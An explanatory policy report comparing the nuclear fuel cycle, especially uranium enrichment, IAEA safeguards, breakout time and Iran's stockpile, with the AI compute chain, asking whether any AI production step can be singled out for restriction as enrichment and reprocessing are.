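# Separating the dangerous steps: the nuclear fuel cycle and AI computing compared

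## How nuclear fuel and AI models are made

The nuclear fuel cycle is the series of industrial steps that takes uranium from the mine to the reactor and then stores or recycles the spent fuel. It supplies fuel for power stations and, with some changes, can supply material for bombs. Governments trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have concentrated on two of its steps: enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, and reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel. Both need specialised plants that inspectors can visit, and many countries run power reactors without either.

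Artificial intelligence (AI) models are also made in a production chain that runs from chip factories through data centres to the finished software. A strategically dangerous AI project would use much the same chips, data centres and training methods as a commercial one. Does that chain contain a step that governments could single out, as they did with enrichment and reprocessing?

### From ore to spent fuel

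Uranium is mined as ore, which in the United States typically contains only 0.05 to 0.3% uranium oxide. A mill crushes the ore, dissolves the uranium out of it and dries the result into a concentrate called yellowcake. Most reactors cannot use yellowcake as it is, because nearly all of its uranium is the wrong isotope. Isotopes are atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, and only uranium-235 is fissile, meaning that neutrons of any energy, including slow ones, can split it. Each split releases heat and more neutrons, which can split other atoms in a chain reaction.

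A conversion plant next turns the yellowcake into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas at 57 °C. The two isotopes in the gas are chemically almost identical, so an enrichment plant separates them by weight, which differs by about 1%. It uses centrifuges, cylinders that spin at very high speed so that the heavier molecules move outwards and the lighter ones collect nearer the centre. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so operators link many of them into a cascade, in which each stage passes slightly enriched gas forward and slightly depleted gas back. They measure the effort in separative work units. The same machines can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. For the common type of reactor, which uses ordinary water, operators stop at about 3 to 5% uranium-235.

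At the fuel fabrication plant, workers turn the gas into uranium dioxide powder, bake the powder into ceramic pellets, seal the pellets in metal tubes and group the tubes into assemblies. In the reactor, a moderator (water, heavy water or graphite) slows the neutrons down so that such dilute fuel can sustain a chain reaction. Some uranium-238 atoms capture neutrons and then decay in two stages into plutonium-239, which is fissile. A uranium-fuelled power reactor therefore always produces plutonium. Fuel that went in at 3% enrichment comes out as roughly 95% uranium-238, 1% uranium-235, 1% plutonium and 3% fission products, the intensely radioactive fragments of split atoms.

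The owner can store the spent fuel and eventually bury it, or send it to a reprocessing plant, which dissolves it and separates the plutonium and uranium from the waste. The plutonium can then go back into a reactor as mixed oxide fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium. Not every country uses every step. Canada's CANDU reactors, for example, use heavy water and can run on natural uranium, so they don't need enrichment.

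### Why the material matters more than the design

A bomb has no moderator and must use fast neutrons to complete its chain reaction in a tiny fraction of a second. The uranium-238 in reactor fuel impedes such a reaction. The critical mass, meaning the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction, is about 50 kg for uranium at 85% enrichment and rises steeply as enrichment falls. At around 5.4% it becomes infinite, so no amount of such uranium would be enough. In practice, specialists classify uranium below 20% enrichment as low-enriched and uranium at 20% or above as highly enriched. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* defines weapons-grade uranium as enriched to 90% or more but warns that all highly enriched uranium could be used in a weapon, given enough material and expertise.

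Plutonium offers a different route. Because it is a different chemical element from uranium, a reprocessing plant can extract it from spent fuel chemically, without separating isotopes. But the fission products in the fuel are so radioactive that the plant has to work remotely, behind heavy shielding.

Designing a weapon isn't trivial either, but a design is information and can spread, while fissile material has to be produced in a plant. The Manhattan Project, which built the first American bombs, spent far more on the factories that made uranium and plutonium than on the laboratory that designed the weapons. The Union of Concerned Scientists calls enrichment "the main barrier" to producing uranium for weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, works from a similar premise when it estimates how long a state would need to turn various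 materials into the metal parts of a bomb. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) assumes that the state has already built and tested every non-nuclear component and only has to obtain the material.

How much material is a matter of convention. The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The figure allows for losses in processing, and is not a critical mass. Its values, with the estimated conversion times, are these:

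| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert into metal weapon parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| The same materials as unirradiated compounds or mixtures | the same | 1–3 weeks |
| The same materials inside irradiated fuel | the same | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 t of natural, 20 t of depleted uranium) | 3–12 months |

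At 90% enrichment, about 28 kg of uranium metal contains 25 kg of uranium-235 and takes up roughly a litre and a half. At 4%, the low-enriched quantity of 75 kg of uranium-235 requires nearly two tonnes of uranium. About 800 kg of typical spent fuel contains 8 kg of plutonium.

The figures have critics. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, quotes a common understanding of the term as the amount needed for one Nagasaki-type bomb, which is more definite than the agency's own wording. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American advocacy group, that the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are technically indefensible and should be cut to about an eighth, which would put them near 1 kg and 3 kg respectively. Under either set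 of values, the material for one bomb is a small amount that inspectors can express in kilograms.

### The treaty bargain and the inspectors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, trades access to nuclear technology for inspection. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a device before 1967: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Article II of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), bars all other members from making or acquiring nuclear weapons. Article III requires them to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. In return, Article IV protects their "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes without discrimination, and commits every member to facilitate exchanges of equipment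 and knowledge. Article VI commits all members, including the five weapon states, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

The words "enrichment" and "reprocessing" do not appear in the treaty. A member that builds an enrichment plant, declares it and admits inspectors breaks no explicit rule, though governments have long argued over how far the Article IV right covers such plants. The special treatment of the two steps comes mostly from the policies of exporting countries.

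Madden (2026), an IAEA evaluator writing in *Viewpoint*, describes safeguards as technical measures to verify that peaceful material does not go to weapons. Each state reports what material it holds and where, and the agency compares those reports with its own measurements, seals, cameras and samples. According to the IAEA, full procedures begin after mining, when uranium reaches a purity suitable for enrichment or fuel fabrication. Material is easier to verify at most reactors and fuel stores, where it sits in sealed items that an inspector can count and identify. Enrichment and reprocessing plants handle it loose, as gas, liquid or powder, so inspectors have to measure flows and stocks and allow for error.

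The agency first built this system around declared sites. In the 1990s, after inspectors found undeclared material and activities in some states, it drew up an additional protocol under which a state supplies broader information, including on its uranium mines. The system is still small for a worldwide industry. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states during 2025, with nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 verified seals. The IAEA reported visiting over 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024.

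How quickly inspectors can detect diversion matters as much as how much they cover. The IAEA (2025) reminded Iran in July 2025 that its goal is to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month, and that verification of Iran's declared stock was overdue. A month is longer than the one to three weeks the agency estimates for converting uranium compounds, though that estimate assumes the state has everything else ready.

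### From chip to model

The AI chain begins with accelerators, processors that carry out very large numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Companies such as Nvidia design them but mostly leave the manufacturing to specialised factories, above all those of TSMC in Taiwan, which print the circuits onto silicon with machines that very few firms can build. Other suppliers add fast memory. Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe this supply chain as highly concentrated in *Part II* of a series on verifying AI development. They regard the chips as a natural place to attach guarantees about how developers use them, because the supply chain is concentrated and because frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time, need accelerators in large numbers.

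Engineers measure the work that chips do in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, like one press of the equals key on a pocket calculator. A modern accelerator can do on the order of a thousand trillion of them per second. If all eight billion people on Earth pressed the key once a second, they would need about 40 million years to reach 10^25 FLOP, which the European Union's AI Act uses as a threshold for training runs.

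No single chip could do that in a useful time either, so developers connect thousands of accelerators in a data centre with a fast network. Such a cluster can work on a single job, the training run, which sets the model's weights. These are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. They are like the sliders on a sound engineer's mixing desk. Every slider's position affects the sound, and anybody who notes down all the positions can reproduce that sound on an identical desk. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights, which start at random values. The training program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word-fragment, or token, with the real one, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

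The cost follows a rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of training tokens)

Training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, at six FLOP per weight per token. One accelerator sustaining 400 trillion FLOP per second would need almost 2,900 years, while 16,000 of them would need about 65 days. The finished weights, at two bytes each, fill 800 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. A thief can copy them and leave the original in place, which is impossible with uranium.

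The first large training run produces a model that predicts text well, and post-training turns it into a useful product. Developers fine-tune the weights on examples of good answers. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, such as mathematics or programming problems, a scoring system grades the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Anyone with the weights and enough computing capacity can repeat post-training, including for a different purpose.

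Inference means running a trained model to produce output. The weights stay fixed, and each token takes about 2 FLOP per weight, a third of the computing needed to train on a token. With enough customers, inference will use more computing in total than the original training run did. Inference also happens during post-training, because the model has to run to attempt the tasks that the scoring system grades. The AI steps therefore overlap, unlike uranium mining and reactor operation.

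A developer can also train a new model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, which is called distillation. The developer can do this without seeing the stronger model's weights, because training on enough of its answers can give the new model some of the same ability.

### The steps that people have proposed to restrict

The nuclear proposals centre on enrichment and reprocessing. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, sets conditions for selling plants, equipment and technology for either step. The guidelines, as reproduced by EDAM (2012), a Turkish research centre, require a buyer, among other things, to belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, comply fully with it, and not be identified in a report before the IAEA's board as in breach of its safeguards agreement. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers go further and refuse to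 sell to any state that did not already have a full-scale, working plant.

Proposals for AI apply to more of the chain. The United States restricts exports of advanced accelerators and of the machines that make them. A narrower proposal would let buyers have inference-only chips, which could run models but would be impractical for training them. Petrie and Aarne propose that accelerators carry a small auditable processor that monitors what the chip does and checks it against agreed rules. The processor would sit inside an enclosure that reveals tampering or responds to it by permanently disabling the chip. It could, for example, check a count of the FLOP in a training run spread over many accelerators. They estimate that a version built into the chips would displace unmodified hardware in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work on it.

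Other proposals apply to the largest training runs rather than to hardware. They would require developers to report or license runs above a set number of FLOP, or would ban such runs. After training, developers guard their weights against theft and forbid customers to distil their models. The most recent target is automated AI research, in which AI systems design, test and train other AI systems.

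## What makes a step separable

A separable step is a stage of production that governments can distinguish from the rest, measure, and restrict without losing most of the civilian benefit. Uranium mining does not meet the last condition, because banning it would hinder bomb-makers but also shut most power reactors. Five tests help to judge how well a step fits this definition: distinctness, countability, dispensability, a meaningful threshold and warning time. The list is this report's own, but writers on nuclear safeguards, arms control and AI make the underlying points separately and under different names.

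### Five tests

A step is distinct if the dangerous activity looks different from the permitted one. A battleship, for example, has large guns and heavy armour that a cargo ship lacks. But enrichment centrifuges look the same whether they are used to make reactor fuel or weapons material.

A step is countable if outsiders can measure its inputs and outputs. The IAEA relies on such measurements to account for uranium. Centrifuge plants also scatter particles that inspectors can detect at some distance. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds no obvious AI equivalent to these particles. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), arms control has relied on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, and no comparable method can reveal in advance that an AI system will do harm. Chips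 and FLOP can be counted, but the count measures the work that went into a model, and the harm depends on what the model can do.

A step is dispensable if most of the civilian benefit survives without it, and a step can be dispensable for one country but not for the world. Most power reactors need enriched fuel, so the world can't give up enrichment, but a single country can if another sells it the fuel. The country also loses little by buying abroad, because enrichment typically accounts for no more than 5% of the total cost of electricity (Acton 2016, *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*). If foreign suppliers doubled the price of enrichment, the country's electricity would cost at most about 5% more.

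A threshold is meaningful if the danger changes in kind there. Uranium has such a threshold at roughly 5.4% enrichment, below which its critical mass is infinite. A 50 km/h speed limit doesn't mark such a change, because driving at 51 is hardly more dangerous than driving at 49. Legislators pick 50 because the police need some number to enforce, and anything countable can have a limit of that kind.

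The last test, warning time, is a comparison:

time needed for misuse > time needed to detect it + time needed to respond

A store of highly enriched uranium oxide fails the test because the IAEA's one-month detection goal is longer than the conversion time, which leaves no time to respond. Low-enriched uranium takes at least three months to convert, so detection within a month would leave at least two months for a response.

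### A theory of which technologies states can restrict

In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) try to explain why states manage to limit some military technologies and not others, using two variables, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on physical appearance, on whether the two uses have separate development paths, on where and how owners deploy the technology, and on how fast a civilian system can become a military one. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which depends partly on how cheap it is.

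Each variable creates a different obstacle. When military and civilian uses look alike, an agreement needs closer monitoring. When the technology is in use everywhere, close monitoring exposes secrets about unrelated forces and industries, so states refuse it. Combining the two gives four predictions, shown here with some of the cases that Vaynman and Volpe assign to each:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
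|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few technical obstacles to agreement: long-range rockets since 1970, satellites before 1970 | Agreements with limited inspections or none: warships, aircraft |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreements with intrusive inspections over a narrow range of activities: nuclear technology | A "dead zone" with almost no workable agreements: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, satellites since 1970 |

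They tested the predictions on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms. Several of these changed character over time, so the list comes to 29 episodes. For each episode, they recorded whether states reached an agreement, what monitoring it contained and what had worried the negotiators. They graded 23 episodes as strongly supporting the theory, one as moderately supporting it and five as neutral. That is a good score, but they were grading their own theory, and only five of the 29 episodes fall in the dead zone. They treat technology as one influence on the outcome, alongside politics and the balance of power.

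Vaynman and Volpe's most persuasive case is the history of long-range rockets, because the civilian and military versions became easier to tell apart. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American intelligence had already located the main Soviet space facilities, but the civilian and military programmes used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States therefore demanded inspections of both programmes, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s both countries had moved missiles into hardened underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still launched from well-known pads above ground. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two governments agreed limits on missiles. Other scholars credit better spy satellites or the rough equality of the two arsenals. Vaynman and Volpe agree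 that such factors made a deal more attractive, but they cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that distinguished the programmes by their boosters and launch sites.

Satellites, by contrast, became harder to distinguish from weapons. Early ones did a few specialised jobs, and the superpowers banned strategic weapons in orbit in 1967 without providing for verification. From the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock to sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Engineers or generals can therefore create or destroy a technology's distinctness while pursuing other aims.

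The theory only partly overlaps with the five tests. Distinguishability covers distinctness and, through the speed of conversion, much of warning time. Integration has some bearing on dispensability, since an economy can hardly do without something it uses everywhere. Countability and thresholds have no counterpart in the theory, which leaves its account of the nuclear case incomplete. Vaynman and Volpe explain that states admitted nuclear inspectors because an enrichment plant or reactor reveals little about tanks and aircraft. That accounts for the inspectors' access, but they could make good use of it because uranium can be measured in kilograms and its enrichment as a percentage.

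For AI they predict "insurmountable challenges", because they expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones and both to be in use everywhere. This prediction is limited in two ways. First, their sample excludes components, such as microprocessors, as well as enabling technologies and means of production. Apart from the nuclear case, which they define as the capacity to produce fissile material, the sample contains nothing much like an AI chip or a training run. Second, the prediction concerns the difference between military and civilian systems. A limit on all training runs above a certain size, whoever conducts them and for whatever purpose, would depend instead on whether civilian users could do without the largest runs.

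In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Vaynman and Volpe have since suggested that governments could deliberately make the difference visible. They propose that leading states and companies require military AI to run on separate hardware or carry a verifiable watermark, and they offer the missile silo as a precedent. The comparison is weaker than it looks because armies dug silos to protect their missiles and would have lost that protection by hiding the missiles among civilian rockets. By contrast, a state that wanted to conceal a military AI system could leave out the watermark without any military disadvantage.

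### Dual use, bottlenecks and visibility

Separability is different from dual use, which means having both civilian and military applications. Vaynman and Volpe observe that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree, and that every modern arms control agreement limits something with civilian value. Knowing that a technology is dual-use is therefore not enough to tell whether a restriction on it will work. Centrifuges for bombs and for power stations are identical, yet governments restrict them by measuring the product and limiting who owns the machines. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) nevertheless argues that restricting military AI while permitting civilian AI is "structurally impossible", because the technologies are identical and only the setting differs.

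The same work classes nuclear technology as separable because of enrichment, whereas Vaynman and Volpe class it as hard to distinguish. Both are right, because they are making different comparisons. An enrichment plant is easy to tell from a mine or a reactor, but it is hard to tell whether the plant serves a weapons programme or power stations.

A supply bottleneck is a stage that very few suppliers can perform, such as making the most advanced AI chips. Whoever controls it can cut off a customer completely, but cannot tell from the goods what the customer will do with them. Unless the controller has another way to see how the goods are used, it cannot block dangerous uses and allow the rest. A separable step makes that selection possible, and it need not be scarce. For example, any state with missiles and a construction industry can dig a missile silo, but a silo is distinct from other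 construction.

Analysts disagree about whether AI has a bottleneck. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe say that AI lacks choke points. They cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which kept producing competitive models despite American export controls. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, describes the chip supply chain as concentrated and often brittle, which fits chip manufacturing better. DeepSeek's progress is evidence that restricted chips got past the controls or that its engineers managed with less computing power, and either could happen even if the bottleneck is real.

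An activity can also be easy to see but hard to interpret. When the superpowers negotiated over a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1963, seismographs could register an underground explosion but could not always distinguish it from an earthquake. According to War on the Rocks, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. Even close inspection does not always settle whether something is allowed. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, the two had an identical first stage, so an inspector examining only that stage could not have told whether it was legal.

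The opposite problem is an activity that would be recognisable but that nobody can find. Acton raises this possibility for laser enrichment. Its developer advertised a plant that would be smaller and use less energy than a centrifuge plant, which might also make a secret plant harder to detect.

### A silo and a fermenter

Missile silos store finished weapons and are not a step in making them, but they are an example of an easy case. They are distinct, because no civilian launch site consists of hardened shafts in remote country. Satellites can count them, although the count does not reveal how many warheads each missile carries. Space programmes do not need them. They take long enough to build that an adversary can notice a growing force, though a missile already in its silo can be launched with only minutes of warning. The only criterion they clearly fail is the threshold. No particular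 number of silos turns a harmless force into a dangerous one, so negotiators have to settle on a figure.

A fermenter is a closed tank in which microorganisms grow in a nutrient liquid. The same tank can produce beer, a vaccine or a pathogen for a weapon, and the three uses look alike from outside. According to War on the Rocks, the plant around it may also contain valuable commercial processes unrelated to weapons. Inspectors can count tanks and measure their volume, but they can't account for the contents as they do with uranium. All enriched uranium starts as mined uranium, whereas microorganisms multiply. A bacterium that divides every half hour has about a billion descendants after 15 hours, so an operator could start a large batch from a sample too small for anyone to miss.

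The food and drug industries also need fermenters. Brewer's yeast and a lethal bacterium differ in kind, but the difference is in the organism, so a limit on the size or number of tanks would not capture it. Warning time may also be short, since the operator of a suitable tank might only have to clean it and put in a different culture. These properties, along with ordinary political disputes, help explain why the Biological Weapons Convention has no standing inspection system.

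An AI computing cluster is about as hard to hide as a field of silos, because it is a large industrial installation that uses a lot of electricity. Its use is closer to that of the fermenter, because the same accelerators can serve commercial products, scientific research, intelligence analysis and weapons programmes.

### Which combinations of failures are fatal

Strength on one test can make up for weakness on another. Naval treaties in 1922 and 1930 limited the tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers, although no particular tonnage makes a fleet dangerous. An arbitrary limit was enough because the ships were distinct and countable. Vaynman and Volpe note that the treaties had no provisions for joint monitoring. Intelligence services could recognise a warship by its guns, armour and engines, often while it was still in the shipyard. No signatory could do without merchant shipping,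 but this was not an obstacle because the treaties could leave it alone.

If a step is not distinct, governments can still do without it. They then need to know only whether a plant exists, and its exact output matters much less. They also get more warning, because a state that wants to misuse a plant has to build one first. If governments need the step, they have to keep it running and measure it closely, which requires a countable product, a threshold that separates harmless from dangerous, and enough access for inspectors to take the measurements. The cost of access depends on how much there is to inspect. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* notes that there are few enough nuclear sites and items for inspection to be considered affordable, and says it is unclear whether the same will hold for AI.

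A step that is neither distinct nor dispensable therefore cannot be controlled if its product cannot be counted or has no meaningful threshold. This is true of the fermenter. A negotiated limit, which made the naval treaties workable, would not help here because a limit low enough to prevent misuse would also shut down breweries and vaccine plants.

If industry has to keep a capacity running and its owner could turn it to forbidden use within days, inspectors can only report what has already happened, however good their measurements are. Where civilian users can spare some of the capacity, governments can lengthen the warning time by limiting stocks or by keeping plants out of particular countries. Vaynman and Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues, suggest that AI could let states convert civilian systems to military use in hours instead of months, which would leave almost no time for detection.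 Their example, the rapid arming of commercial drones in the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war, shows that quick conversion is possible, but the estimate of hours is a conjecture about later AI systems.

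## Uranium enrichment: one machine, two products

The same centrifuges can make both reactor fuel and bomb material, so inspectors have to check how operators connect the machines and what they feed into them.

### From one centrifuge to a cascade

A centrifuge is a thin-walled cylinder that spins inside a vacuum casing. It separates uranium hexafluoride molecules, which have a mass of 349 units if they contain uranium-235 and 352 if they contain uranium-238. In many designs, a temperature difference between top and bottom makes the gas circulate along the cylinder, which repeats the separation many times within one machine. Scoops then draw off the gas richer in uranium-235 and the poorer gas in separate streams.

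Natural uranium contains one atom of uranium-235 for about every 140 of uranium-238. Suppose each stage of a cascade raises this ratio by 15%. About 14 stages then take the uranium to 4.5%, a typical level for power-station fuel, and about 51 take it to 90%. The stages differ in size because the operator discards most of the material on the way. Making 1 kg of uranium at 90% takes about 218 kg of natural uranium at the start but only a few kilograms near the end. Most of the machines are therefore in the early stages, working side by side.

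The operator of a reactor-fuel cascade can re-pipe it into a longer, narrower one that reaches 90%, or leave the pipes alone and send the product through again. A cascade that turns natural uranium into 4.5% uranium multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by about 6.6. If every later pass did the same, the second would reach about 24%, the third 67% and the fourth 93%.

### Where the work goes

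Engineers calculate the effort from the amounts and enrichment levels of three quantities: the feed F, the product P and the tails W, which is the depleted uranium left over. Uranium that goes in must come out, and so must uranium-235. Writing x for the share of uranium-235 in each:

F = P + W

F × x(F) = P × x(P) + W × x(W)

The separative work, in separative work units (SWU), is then:

SWU = P × V(x(P)) + W × V(x(W)) − F × V(x(F))

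where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

V, called the value function, is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows without limit as the uranium approaches either pure isotope, so the formula measures how far the plant has separated the isotopes.

Take 1 kg of product at 90%, made from natural uranium at 0.711% with tails at 0.3%. The feed is (0.9 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) = 218.2 kg, which leaves 217.2 kg of tails. The value function gives 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. Multiplying by the masses:

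SWU = 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6 ≈ 193

The same calculation for 1 kg at 4.5% gives 6.23 SWU. An operator who starts from 4.5% uranium, and again leaves tails at 0.3%, needs 21.4 kg of it for each kilogram at 90%. Those 21.4 kg have already taken 133 SWU, which is 69% of the 193. Repeating the exercise for higher starting levels, and scaling up to one significant quantity (27.8 kg of uranium at 90%), gives:

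| Starting uranium | Needed for 1 kg at 90% | Share of the work already done | SWU still needed for one significant quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.711% | 218 kg | 0% | 5,360 |
| 4.5% | 21.4 kg | 69% | 1,660 |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 90% | 510 |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 98% | 130 |

Enriching uranium to 4.5% takes more than two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90%, because by then the plant has already removed about nine-tenths of the material.

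A large power reactor uses about 20 tonnes of fuel at 4.5% a year. Enriching that fuel takes 20,000 kg × 6.23 SWU/kg, or about 125,000 SWU, which is a modest annual capacity for a commercial plant but a very large one for a weapons programme. At 5,360 SWU each, the same plant could produce about 23 significant quantities a year from natural uranium. If the operator instead fed in 4.5% uranium from stock, the first significant quantity would take 1,660 SWU, or about five days of the plant's work. Real operators would need longer, because they would have to re-pipe or refill the cascades and would lose some efficiency.

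### Breakout time

Breakout time is the time from a decision to break the rules to having enough material for one weapon. For an enrichment plant, a first estimate is:

breakout time ≈ SWU still needed ÷ SWU the plant can do per year

Negotiators can therefore lengthen breakout time by limiting the number of machines, which slows enrichment, or by limiting the size and enrichment level of the uranium stockpile, which leaves more work to do. The 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six world powers did both, allowing Iran to enrich with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type and to keep 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to no more than 3.67%. The American government said these limits would keep breakout time at a year or more, compared with the two to three months it estimated before the agreement.

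The formula supports that claim. The permitted hexafluoride contained about 203 kg of uranium, which would have yielded at most 7.6 kg at 90%. Iran would have had to make the other 20 kg from natural uranium, bringing the total work to about 4,400 SWU. If each machine did 0.9 SWU a year, a common estimate for that type, 5,060 of them would have done about 4,550 SWU a year and finished in just under a year, before any delay for re-piping. A hurried operator could leave 0.4% of uranium-235 in the tails instead of 0.3%, which would reduce the work on natural uranium by about 12% but require a third more natural uranium.

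With enough uranium already enriched to 60%, the same machines would take about ten days. Breakout time includes only the time to produce the material, so a state would still have to turn the gas into metal and build the rest of the weapon.

### How inspectors tell fuel from bomb material

Inspectors' basic method is bookkeeping: they add what the plant received to what it held at the start of the period, subtract what it shipped and what it still holds, and see whether anything is missing. A plant that fuels one large reactor takes in about 204 tonnes of natural uranium a year, containing about 1,450 kg of uranium-235. A measurement error of 0.2% would be about 3 kg, far below the 75 kg that makes a significant quantity in low-enriched uranium. In a plant 40 times as large, the same percentage would be about 116 kg, which is more than a significant quantity, so accounting becomes less conclusive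 as plants grow.

An operator could also evade the bookkeeping by bringing in undeclared uranium feed, or by enriching to a higher level for a few weeks and then blending the product back down. To catch this, inspectors wipe surfaces in the plant with cotton cloths, and laboratories measure the isotopes in single microscopic particles from the cloths. If a particle is enriched above the declared level, the operator has to explain it, even if the books balance.

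Inspectors also check the pipework against the operator's declared design. In January 2023, during an unannounced visit to Iran's Fordow plant, they found two cascades connected in an undeclared way. Their swipe samples contained particles enriched to 83.7%, although Iran had declared 60%. Iran attributed the particles to unintended fluctuations. The particles did not prove that Iran had accumulated material enriched to that level.

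Design checks only help if inspectors learn about a plant in time. Under the original rule, a state normally had to submit the design of a new plant at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The current rule requires the state to submit design information as soon as it decides to build. Iran stopped applying the current rule in February 2021. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran is the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that does not follow the rule.

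Verification is cheap by the standards of national defence. The IAEA (2025) estimated that verifying the 2015 limits and applying the additional protocol in Iran cost €10.4 million a year, of which €4.6 million came from voluntary contributions.

### The 20% line

The 20% line between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium reflects the rise in critical mass as enrichment falls. At 20%, a critical mass is several hundred kilograms, and a weapon containing that much uranium would be heavy and hard to assemble quickly enough. But critical mass changes smoothly with enrichment, with no jump at 20%. The United States was already using 20% as an administrative limit in 1955, when it began signing agreements to supply other countries with research-reactor fuel enriched up to that level. Governments have since converted many research reactors from highly enriched fuel to fuel at 19.75%.

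The 20% line used to matter little for power stations because their fuel stayed far below it. Many designs for small reactors now call for high-assay low-enriched uranium, which is enriched to between 5% and 20%. They often use fuel close to the upper end because it packs more uranium-235 into a smaller core. In 2024 a group of American specialists, including Richard Garwin, who had designed the first hydrogen bomb device, argued in the journal *Science* that a state could make a bomb from less than about a tonne of such fuel without enriching it further. They proposed an enrichment limit of 10 to 12%. The traditional view is that a weapon made from uranium at 20% is possible in theory but impractical to design.

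Outsiders can hardly settle that argument, because the weapon calculations are secret. The separative work figures are a simpler reason for caution. Uranium at just under 20% needs less than a third of the further work that 4.5% uranium needs to reach weapons grade, yet the IAEA gives both the same conversion time. Five tonnes of fuel at 19.75% would be enough feed for about 39 significant quantities. Whatever the truth about crude bombs, a country with a stock of this fuel and a small enrichment plant would have a much shorter breakout time than one with ordinary fuel.

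### Iran: a measured stock that disappeared from view

The United States left the 2015 agreement in 2018. Iran began to exceed its limits the following year and reached 60% in April 2021. By 13 June 2025, the IAEA estimates, Iran held 9,040.5 kg of enriched uranium as hexafluoride:

| Enrichment level | Uranium |
|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg |
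| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg |

Inspectors had directly verified all but 8 kg of the uranium enriched to 60%. Iran's power reactor at Bushehr runs on low-enriched fuel from Russia and its research reactor in Tehran on 20% fuel, so a stock of this size had no evident civilian use in the country. The stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, a little over ten significant quantities. According to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, gave a similar figure of up to ten bombs but added that this did not mean Iran had one.

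Raising the whole stock to 90% would take about 1,330 SWU, roughly 1% of the enrichment work needed to make a year's fuel for one large reactor. If the operator left the tails at 20%, about 560 SWU would still yield nine significant quantities. A plant for this final step could therefore be very small. The material would take up around 130 litres as solid hexafluoride, although the owner would have to divide it among many small containers to prevent an accidental chain reaction.

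On 13 June 2025 Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear sites, and on 22 June the United States struck three of them. According to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, the attacks destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that inspectors knew about. Iran had just declared a fourth plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors were due there on the day the bombing started and have never seen it. The IAEA does not know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

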